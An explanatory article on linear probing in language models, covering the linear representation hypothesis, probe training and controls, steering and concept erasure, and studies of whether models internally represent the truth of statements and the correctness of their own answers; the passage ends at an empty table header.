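# Linearly readable concepts in language models: truth, world state and task, before and after alignment training

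## What is a linearly readable concept, and how is one found?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. It computes many intermediate numbers along the way, and researchers have long searched these for traces of concepts that a person would recognise, such as the gender of a noun, the language of a sentence or the truth of a statement. A simple tool called a *linear probe* often finds them. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. If a probe separates true statements from false ones on examples not used to set its weights, then truth is *linearly readable* from those numbers.

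Linear readability is a modest property, because a concept can be readable in a model's internals without affecting what the model does.

### Tokens, layers and activations

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, every layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that came in. With xₗ for the vector at one position as it enters layer l, the layer computes

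m = xₗ + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

xₗ₊₁ = m + MLP(m)

Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. An *activation*, or hidden state, is the value of the stream at one token position in one layer. It consists of a few hundred numbers in a small model and several thousand in a large one. At the end, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the last activation with that token's vector, then turns the scores into probabilities.

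Linear methods are appealing partly because the residual stream is a sum. As Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, any linear function of the residual stream splits into a contribution from each earlier component. Someone who finds a concept with a linear probe can therefore trace which head or MLP put it there. A *direction* is a vector in activation space along which a concept is supposed to vary. For example, moving one way along it might mean "more probably French" and moving the other way "more probably English".

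A model that has only learned to predict text is a *base model*. If it is given a question, it may well continue with three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers then put it through *post-training*. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples of good answers, followed by preference training, which uses judgements about which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model that scores answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs. *Alignment training* is the part of post-training in which developers try to make the model helpful, honest and safe. Post-training changes the network's weights, so the same sentence can produce different activations before and after it.

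### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts are directions is older than large language models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues, working with small recurrent networks, noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". If that holds in general, adding one fixed vector to the vector for any male word gives roughly the vector for its female counterpart. Researchers disputed from the start how generally it holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on the usual analogy test but under 30% on a larger one.

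Elhage and colleagues gave the hypothesis its modern form in 2022: neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. They tied it to a second idea, *superposition*. A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than that. But a space of that size has room for an enormous number of directions that are *almost* perpendicular. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, restate the proposal as a formula for the activation x on an input t:

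x(t) = Σᵢ fᵢ(t) vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ(t) is its strength, which is zero on most inputs. There are far more features than dimensions, and any two directions have a dot product no larger than some small δ. This causes interference, meaning that a probe along one direction also picks up a little of every other active feature.

What "linear" means in all this took some sorting out. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three meanings in circulation:

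- *Subspace*: the differences between matched pairs (king and queen, man and woman) all point the same way.
- *Measurement*: a linear probe can read the concept.
- *Intervention*: adding a vector changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

They then proved how the three relate at the last layer of a model. Vectors from matched output words give a probe, and vectors from matched contexts ("He is the monarch of England", "She is the monarch of England") give a steering vector. These two kinds of vector are in different spaces, but Park and colleagues constructed a special inner product, a rule for measuring angles, under which they coincide. Ordinary angles are unreliable here because the model's output depends only on dot products between the last activation and the vocabulary vectors, so one can stretch the first space and shrink the second to match without changing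 any prediction. Training therefore doesn't guarantee that a cosine similarity of, say, 0.3 between two concept directions is meaningful.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers a theoretical explanation for why directions appear. It models text as produced by hidden yes-or-no concepts and proves that learning the next-token probabilities leads to linear structure, whatever the architecture. This theory too is about the last layer, but experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. Linear structure also depends on the data. In work by Merullo and colleagues that the survey describes, relations between words that often occur together, such as country and capital, had a linear form, while less frequent pairings, such as company and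 chief executive, did not.

The best-known counterexamples to the idea that each concept is a single direction are the days of the week and the months of the year. Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions. In one group, the days of the week formed a circle, in order, and in another the months did the same. A single direction can't represent a circle, because flattening a circle onto a line makes its two sides overlap.

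Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle to compute. They posed problems such as "Two days from Monday is", of which Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On problems about months, the two models answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. The researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token onto a unit circle, moved the activation to a different day's position on the circle, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

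The weekday circle is a smaller exception than the paper's title suggests because, as Engels and colleagues note, it lies in a flat plane, so a linear probe with two outputs can read it. The weekdays may also be separate states rather than points on a continuous circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations in Llama-3.1-8B around the ring at constant speed, starting from an early layer. The model's behaviour changed in steps, hardly at all near each weekday and quickly in between, as one would expect of seven separate states arranged in a circle. Either way, reading the weekday takes more than one direction.

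Lee and colleagues argue that we can't say whether the linear representation hypothesis is true until it is stated more specifically. The strong version, that *all* features are directions, is false if calendar concepts count as features. The weak version, that *some* features are directions, can't be refuted, because any counterexample can be placed among the other features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically and calls it "not one hypothesis but a family". Lee and colleagues' survey proposes specifying the model, the place in the model, the concept and the data before making a claim. A concept counts as linearly represented there if some linear map predicts it with an expected error below a stated tolerance. This makes the claim falsifiable and discourages the common habit of assuming the hypothesis to justify linear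 tools. By the survey's count, 11 papers used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 did in 2025, and a substantial share of the literature makes this assumption.

### Training and testing a probe

Suppose the concept is the truth of simple statements about cities. A researcher writes a few thousand of them, half true ("The city of Tokyo is in Japan") and half false ("The city of Chicago is in Canada"), and labels each one y = 1 or y = 0. The model processes every statement, and the researcher saves one activation h per statement, always from the same layer and the same kind of token. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, read the activation at the full stop, because at the last word the largest differences sometimes reflected the word itself ("China") rather than the sentence's truth.

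The language model stays frozen from here on. Only the probe learns. The usual choice is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

p(h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Fitting means choosing the weights w and the offset b so as to minimise

−Σᵢ [ yᵢ log p(hᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(hᵢ)) ] + λ|w|²

The sum penalises confident mistakes, and the last term keeps the weights small to limit overfitting. With 4,000 dimensions and 4,000 statements in general position, some flat boundary separates the classes perfectly for any set of labels, even random ones, so accuracy on the training statements doesn't show that a concept is linearly readable.

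The other common recipe involves no fitting. Take the mean activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and the mean activation of the false ones, μ⁻, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This is the *mean-difference direction*. Marks and Tegmark turn it into a classifier, σ(θ·h) on centred data, which they call a mass-mean probe. For test statements of the same kind as the training statements, they use a corrected form, σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹h), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class means. The correction tilts the boundary away from directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. The corrected form is equivalent to Fisher's linear discriminant analysis of 1936. Marks and Tegmark also prove that logistic regression finds this corrected direction, given unlimited data and the same spread in both classes.

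Researchers test a probe on data it was not trained on. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20%. A random split can still overstate how well a probe works, because if Tokyo appears in both parts, the probe may have learned something about Tokyo. A stricter test, called *probe transfer*, uses a different dataset with other topics or sentence structures. Researchers report either accuracy or the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUROC needs no threshold, so it is useful when all the scores on a new dataset shift up or down together.

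### The best classifier and the best steering vector

Logistic regression and the mean difference can give different directions, and a two-dimensional toy example shows why. The numbers here are a minimal version of a case that Marks and Tegmark describe with hypothetical data.

Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let f be a nuisance feature, also +1 or −1, which has nothing to do with truth; perhaps it marks whether the city is a capital. The model stores truth along (1,0) and the nuisance along (1,1), so the activation is

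h = t(1,0) + f(1,1) = (t + f, f)

The two directions are not perpendicular, which superposition makes the normal case. There are four possible activations:

| t | f | activation h | h·(1,0) | h·(1,−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 |

The true statements have mean (1,0) and the false ones (−1,0), so the mean difference is (2,0), which points exactly along the direction in which the model stores truth. It classifies poorly, because one true case and one false case both score 0. The direction (1,−1) classifies all four cases correctly, because the nuisance f cancels in h·(1,−1) = (t + f) − f = t. It also gives the widest possible gap between the classes, and logistic regression converges to the widest-gap direction when the classes are perfectly separable. Correcting the mean difference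 for covariance gives nearly the same direction. If a little independent noise of variance ε is added to each coordinate, so that Σ has an inverse, Σ⁻¹(1,0) points along (1 + ε, −1).

Steering should turn the false statement at (0,1) into the corresponding true one at (2,1). Adding the mean difference (2,0) does exactly this. Adding (1,−1) gives (1,0) instead. The classifier labels this point true, because the score has risen from −1 to +1, but (1,0) is not one of the four activations the model produces. Since (1,−1) = 2(1,0) − (1,1), adding it changes t by 2, as intended, but also lowers f from 1 to 0. Any computation that uses f in later layers will then go wrong.

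In Park and colleagues' terms, truth has one vector for reading and another for writing. To read truth without picking up f, a probe needs a direction perpendicular to (1,1), the direction along which f varies, and (1,−1) is one. Moving along (1,0) writes truth without disturbing f, because (0,1), the vector that reads f cleanly, is perpendicular to (1,0). Reading and writing use the same vector only if the two concepts are perpendicular. The difference also appears in real models. Marks and Tegmark found probes with very similar accuracy whose directions differed several-fold in their effect on LLaMA-2-13B's answers. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same distinction for image models, where a linear boundary between classes does not guarantee a consistent direction for moving from one class to another.

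The toy example favors the mean difference because truth and the nuisance are statistically independent in it. If capitals appeared mostly in the true statements, μ⁺ − μ⁻ would include a multiple of (1,1), and the mean difference would be contaminated too. Subtracting the means cannot remove this contamination, so the dataset has to be balanced.

### What accuracy cannot show

A probe is itself trained, so some of its accuracy may come from what it learns in training rather than from what the language model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much. They worked with ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, and with probes that predict each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. For the *control task*, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept it fixed, so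 that "dog" might always count as a verb. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe (part-of-speech tagging) | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
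| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLP are almost equally accurate, but the MLP could have learned almost any labelling, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. This is a good argument for linear probes, although the linear probe also learned much of an arbitrary labelling, scoring 71.2% on random tags. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because word identity is easier to read from the first.

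*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because the best model for one is a pure memoriser, and because they don't resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it only one tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a practical problem. Its method, which probes a model through prompts, scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By that measure it would be the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests ranked it the most selective. The results conflict because activations encode which word is present, and a word's identity is enough to predict its label in a control task. Control tasks wrongly assume that activations carry no information about the random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020)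 doesn't subtract control-task accuracy from real-task accuracy. It counts how many bits it takes to transmit the real labels to someone who already has the activations, and a probe that requires a lot of data or a complicated rule needs more bits.

The method remains in use because researchers can design the control around the shortcut they are worried about. A good example is *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), whose probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to recovery when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning lead to recovery more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes outperformed the shuffled-label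 control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

A *randomly initialised baseline* measures how accurate a probe can be when the network itself is untrained. The researcher trains the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Nanda and colleagues did this for a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Their probe classified each square into one of three states, with about 99% accuracy in the trained model's later layers and 34 to 37% in the random one. They also used a tougher baseline without a network. Always guessing the most likely state of each square at that point in the game is 61.8% accurate.

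A probe can pass all of these checks and still detect something that only correlates with the concept. High selectivity doesn't rule this out, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, takes it to show that the representation encodes the target property. Random labels are unrelated both to truth and to everything that correlates with truth in the dataset, so comparing against them can't separate the two. For example, a probe that detects whether two words often appear together, as "Paris" and "France" do, could do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, which would give it excellent selectivity even though it isn't a probe for truth. Park and colleagues give a similar example, in which French text is disproportionately about men and a probe for French can partly detect maleness. Distinguishing a concept from a correlated property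 requires test data in which one occurs without the other.

Even a probe for exactly the right concept doesn't show what the model does with it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the shortcomings of the probing framework. The most important one here is that probing is "correlational, not causal", as Nanda and colleagues put it.

### Readable, used, controllable

People often use the phrase "the model represents X" for three different claims, each with its own tests. The first is that X is *readable*, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations. The second is that the model *uses* X, meaning that the computation that produces the output depends on that information. The third is that X is *controllable*, meaning that changing the activation in a particular way changes the output as if X had changed. Lee and colleagues make a similar distinction between forming a representation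 and using it, and they criticize the literature for often conflating the two.

The test for whether a concept is linearly readable is a linear probe's accuracy on held-out data, with the controls already described. Checking whether the probe transfers to dissimilar datasets narrows down which concept it reads. Held-out accuracy, however high, gives no evidence about whether the model uses that concept.

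*Activation patching* gives evidence about whether a model uses the information in its activations. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, such as a question about whether Toronto is in Canada, and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on a prompt that differs in one respect, such as the same question about Chicago, but replaces the activation at one layer and token position with the saved one. If the answer moves from "false" towards "true", something at that layer and position affects the answer. Marks and Tegmark used this method to choose which activations to probe. Patching shows *where* relevant information is, but a whole activation carries everything that differs between the two prompts, including the name of the city. To tie the effect to one concept, a researcher has to patch only the part of the activation that encodes it, as Engels and colleagues did with the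 circle of weekdays.

*Concept erasure* works by subtraction. For a direction v of length 1, the simplest version removes the component of the activation along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

If the model then fails at tasks that need the concept, and at little else, this is evidence that the model was using the concept. A null result is hard to interpret, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere or the erasure may have been incomplete. In the toy example, erasing the perfect classifier's direction, (1,−1), leaves (f + t/2)(1,1), from which a new linear probe still gets three cases out of four right. Erasing (1,0) instead leaves only (0, f), with no trace of truth. So removing the best direction for reading a concept can leave much of the concept in place. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues published LEACE, a closed-form method that guards against this for linear probes, though a non-linear probe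 may still find something.

*Steering* tests control. During a run, one adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, h′ = h + αv, and watches the output. Success shows that the direction can be used to control the output. It is also some evidence that the model itself uses the direction, but weaker than it seems, since a large enough push along almost any direction will change the output somehow. A fair test compares v with random directions of the same length and checks whether unrelated abilities suffer. Steering can also push the activation to a place where no text would put it, as in the toy example. Gupta and colleagues found that ordinary text puts almost no activations in the stretches between weekdays on the ring, though a steering vector can pass through them.

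The same study includes a case in which a concept is readable along a direction that has little effect on the model's prediction. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation slightly along the ring towards Tuesday, as though the angle encoded the time. Gupta and colleagues confirmed that the shift is systematic, so the time of day is faintly readable from the ring. The shift is at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and an irrelevant phrase like "very rainy" causes shifts of similar size. When they moved the weekday's activation along the ring in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour stayed almost unchanged. Moving the activation the same distance off the ring, along the direction in which late and early times differ, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

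## Do language models represent whether a statement is true?

Truth is harder to probe for than the day of the week. The word "Monday" appears in the text, but nothing in the wording of "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" marks the sentence as true. A probe that correctly classifies such sentences on a topic it wasn't trained on must be using something the model learned about the world, or at least about what people write. Because language models produce falsehoods as fluently as facts, a probe that detects truth in the activations would also provide a check that doesn't rely on the model's answers.

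### Supervised classifiers

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave a reason to expect such a signal: a model trained to predict text does better if it represents whether the last sentence was true, because true and false sentences tend to be followed by different text. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is quite likely to be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" may well be followed by text about the other planets.

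"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced a dataset of 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Most were generated from tables. A true sentence used values from one row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), and a false one took a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). A classifier was trained on a language model's hidden-layer activations for five topics and tested on the sixth. It was a small feedforward network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% on OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook, and 83% on LLaMA-2-7B, where accuracy ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities.

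The same classifier scored only 54% on sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model, so the wording of the sentences apparently reveals little about whether they are true. Prompting OPT-6.7b with a few labelled examples also gave 54%. The probability a model assigns to a sentence is a poor measure of truth too, since it depends heavily on the sentence's length and on how common its words are. OPT-6.7b assigned "The Earth is flat" a probability almost 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", while the classifier scored the first at 0.03 and the second at 0.62.

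The results were weaker on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, about half of them true. Accuracy at the best layer was 64%, because the classifier accepted too many sentences as true. Tuning the threshold on some of these sentences raised accuracy on the rest to 71%. GPT-4 got 84% right when asked which of the sentences were true, so the failure of prompting may have had more to do with OPT-6.7b than with prompting itself. The paper's title also overstates what the experiments tested, since a model isn't lying when it reads a false sentence or completes a sentence wrongly.

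### Finding a truth direction without labels

A supervised probe is limited by its labels. People can't label an answer if they can't tell whether it is right, and if they share a misconception, the probe may learn it. A few months earlier, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) had proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which gets around this by using logical consistency instead of labels.

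Take a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with the answer "No" (x⁻). Nobody has to know which version is true to know that exactly one of them is. CCS looks for a linear probe p, with outputs between 0 and 1, that respects this fact on many such pairs. Its loss has two terms:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

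The consistency term asks the two probabilities to add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term asks for one of the two to be close to 0. That term alone would be satisfied by a probe that answers 0 to everything, which the consistency term penalises. Some example values show how they work together:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
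|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A probe can achieve a perfect loss by detecting only whether the text ends in "Yes", because it then outputs 1 for the "Yes" version of every pair and 0 for the "No" version, whichever is true. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and do the same for the "No" versions. The two groups then have the same average, so the final word no longer separates them.

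CCS sorts the statements into two groups without determining which group is true, because reversing all the probe's answers leaves them just as consistent and confident. Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever assignment of "true" and "false" to the groups gave the higher accuracy. They describe a way to identify the true group without labels in principle, but their reported accuracies don't use it.

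The tests covered six models and ten datasets, including sentiment classification, story completion and common-sense questions. One model, T0, had trained on nine of the ten datasets, so the averages exclude it. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2%, against 67.2% for prompting with a correction for the model's bias towards one answer. A supervised probe, logistic regression trained with labels, reached 83.7%. On GPT-J, the only one of the six with the left-to-right design of today's chat models, CCS scored 61.7%, compared with 56.0% for prompting and 50% for guessing.

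Burns and colleagues also tested misleading prompts, which put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seems to have still represented the right answers when its outputs were wrong. However, a footnote reports that a prefix of *correctly* answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have made the outputs less accurate. CCS was also less robust when applied to activations from UnifiedQA's decoder, the half of the network that writes the answer, where its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

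Properties other than truth can also satisfy the two loss terms. For example, a typical internet user would agree with one member of each pair and not the other, so a probe for that agreement could reach a loss of zero. The loss narrows the search to properties that behave like truth under negation. Identifying which of these the probe has found requires testing it on statements for which they differ.

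### Simple statements and three sizes of Llama

Before Marks and Tegmark's study, probes had failed after simple changes to the statements, such as adding "not", and critics suspected that the probes were detecting something that only correlated with truth in the training data. Marks and Tegmark responded by narrowing the question. They studied whether a factual statement is true or false, not whether an answer to a question is correct, a speaker is deceptive or a model follows instructions. They wrote statements so simple that the models had very probably learned the facts, so a probe's failure couldn't be blamed on the model lacking them.

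Each dataset has one topic and one template. Some statements place a city in a country, some translate a Spanish word ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'"), and some compare two numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Other datasets contain negated city and translation statements, or pairs of city statements joined with "and" or "or". Statements in the same dataset differ in almost nothing but their facts, though the datasets differ widely from one another. Three messier collections from earlier work, including Azaria and Mitchell's statements about companies, served as additional tests. The models were LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

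Marks and Tegmark first used activation patching on the Toronto and Chicago statements described earlier. Each prompt contained two example statements marked TRUE or FALSE and a third for the model to judge. They measured how far each patched activation moved the answer towards "TRUE". In LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of activations mattered. The first was at the name of the city and probably encodes which city it is. The second was at the very end of the prompt, where the activations already translate directly into words such as "true". The third was at the last word of the statement and its full stop. These positions come at the end of the statement and before the request for a verdict, so one would expect the statement's truth to be stored there. The 70B model showed this pattern for cities but not for Spanish translations.

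They then gave the models only the statements, without the examples or the request for a verdict, and projected the activations onto the two directions in which the activations varied most. True and false statements separated visibly in the 13B and 70B models. Whether they separated in the same direction across datasets depended on model size. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by superficial features such as the word "eighty". In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements each separated into true and false, but in opposite directions. In the 70B model, they separated in the same direction.

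Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one or two datasets and tested them on all the others, and accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets rose with model size. Probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy in both the 13B and the 70B model, whether the method was logistic regression, the mean difference or CCS. Sentences about numbers and sentences about Spanish nouns seem to have little in common apart from being true or false. But a probe's score is weaker evidence when the wording alone helps predict whether a statement is true. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing each score with a *floor*, the score achievable from simple features of the input without the model's activations. Garg applied floors computed from the text alone to four well-known probing claims, including one about truth. Some of the claims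 held, while the text itself largely explained others.

Training a probe on a statement together with its opposite usually helped, because the probe then can't rely on word association. "Paris" and "France" are just as closely associated in "Paris is not in France" as in "Paris is in France", but only the second statement is true.

### Truth or probability?

The probes may instead detect probable text, since true statements are often more probable. The log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 for the plain city statements and 0.95 for the Spanish translations. A probe that succeeds on these two datasets might therefore be detecting only probability.

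Truth and probability are negatively correlated in negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the 70B model rates France the most probable country, which makes the statement false. The correlation is −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. A probe that detects probability instead of truth should therefore get most negated statements wrong.

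Marks and Tegmark built such a probe for comparison. They collected passages of text that made no factual claim and ended each with either the most likely or the hundredth most likely next token, according to LLaMA-13B. Probes trained to tell these endings apart did well on the Spanish translations, as expected from the correlation of 0.95 between truth and probability. They did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. Probes trained on city statements and their negations did well on both kinds of dataset, so the models must encode something relevant to truth beyond how plausible a text is.

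This result rules out one alternative explanation but not others. The true statements in the experiment, such as "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four", are also widely believed and easy to verify. Using simple, uncontroversial statements made the experiment clean, but it also meant that the data can't separate these three properties, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge.

### Making a model treat false statements as true

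To test whether the directions affect what a model does, Marks and Tegmark added them to the activations at the end of a statement and asked the model whether the statement was true or false. All the tests used Spanish translations, while the directions came from other datasets. This made the tests stricter than those in earlier work such as inference-time intervention, a 2023 method that shifts activations to get more truthful answers.

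They measured success as a *normalised indirect effect*. Let PD be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", with PD⁺ its average over true statements and PD⁻ its average over false ones. Let PD⁻\* be the average over false statements after adding the direction. Then

NIE (false to true) = (PD⁻\* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

In an invented example, true statements average 0.8 and false ones −0.6. If the intervention raises the average for false statements to 0.59, the effect is 1.19 / 1.4 = 0.85. A value of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The opposite test subtracts the direction from true statements and swaps the roles of true and false in the calculation.

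| Training data | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Larger and smaller | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
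| Larger and smaller | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

When the probes are trained on statements about cities and their negations, intervening with the mean-difference direction nearly reverses the 13B model's true-or-false answers about Spanish words (0.85 and 0.97, where 1 is a full reversal). The logistic regression direction shifts them a third to a half of the way (0.33 and 0.52). As expected from the toy example, the two probes classify statements about equally well but differ in how much their directions change the model's answers.

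However, part of the gap may come from the length of the added vector. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it raises the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one. The added vector is therefore the projection of the mean difference, μ⁺ − μ⁻, onto the probe's direction, so it is longest when the probe uses the mean difference itself. If logistic regression's direction is at 60 degrees to the mean difference, its vector is half as long. Comparing directions at equal length would show how much of the advantage remains.

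The awkward result is that the mean difference between probable and improbable text endings, which isn't a truth direction, scored 0.70 at turning false into true in the 13B model and 0.54 at the reverse. The direction from number comparisons scored only 0.26 and 0.53, even though its probe classified the same Spanish statements almost perfectly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the 0.95 correlation between truth and probability on Spanish translations may be responsible, and they list the result among their open questions.

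The classification tests separate truth from probability because they include negated statements. The intervention tests use only translations without negation, where a push towards "probable" should have much the same effect as a push towards "true", so they don't separate the two. Repeating the intervention on negated translations would distinguish a push towards "probable" from a push towards "true".

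### The truth of a statement and the correctness of an answer

In the work described so far, the model mostly read statements supplied by researchers. Other studies test whether activations reveal that the model's *own answer* is wrong. Researchers usually create false statements by picking a wrong value at random ("The city of Baghdad is in China"), whereas a model's wrong answer is one that was probable under the model. The labels also depend on the model, since one model may correctly answer a question that another gets wrong.

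Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four Mistral and Llama 3 models answer questions from ten datasets in their own words, then trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct. The signal is strongest at the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", whereas earlier work often probed the last token of the whole response. For the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best method using only output probabilities. The gain was smaller for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, from 0.81 to 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the best output-probability method. On tasks that needed a different skill from the one they were trained on, the probes rarely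 outperformed output probabilities.

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers per question and used the probe to choose one. This improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried, and by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of question, including those that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right. They conclude that a model may encode the correct answer and still generate a wrong one. The overall improvement is a fairer measure than the largest gains, because the model's usual answer is bound to score badly on questions selected because it usually gets them wrong.

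Such a probe may detect something closer to uncertainty than to falsehood. In the same study, probes had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 at recognising questions on which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it kept repeating one wrong answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) explains this gap by arguing that hidden states encode whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether the result is true. On this account, errors are easy to detect when the model makes up something unconnected to the question, and hard to detect when it recalls a wrong association through the same process that produces correct answers. Errors of the second kind are more common for popular topics.

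Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, studied cases where a probe and the model's output disagree. They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J on three datasets: BoolQ (yes-no questions), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false claims).

| Accuracy (%) | BoolQ, GPT2-XL | BoolQ, GPT-J | SciQ, GPT2-XL | SciQ, GPT-J | CREAK, GPT2-XL | CREAK, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
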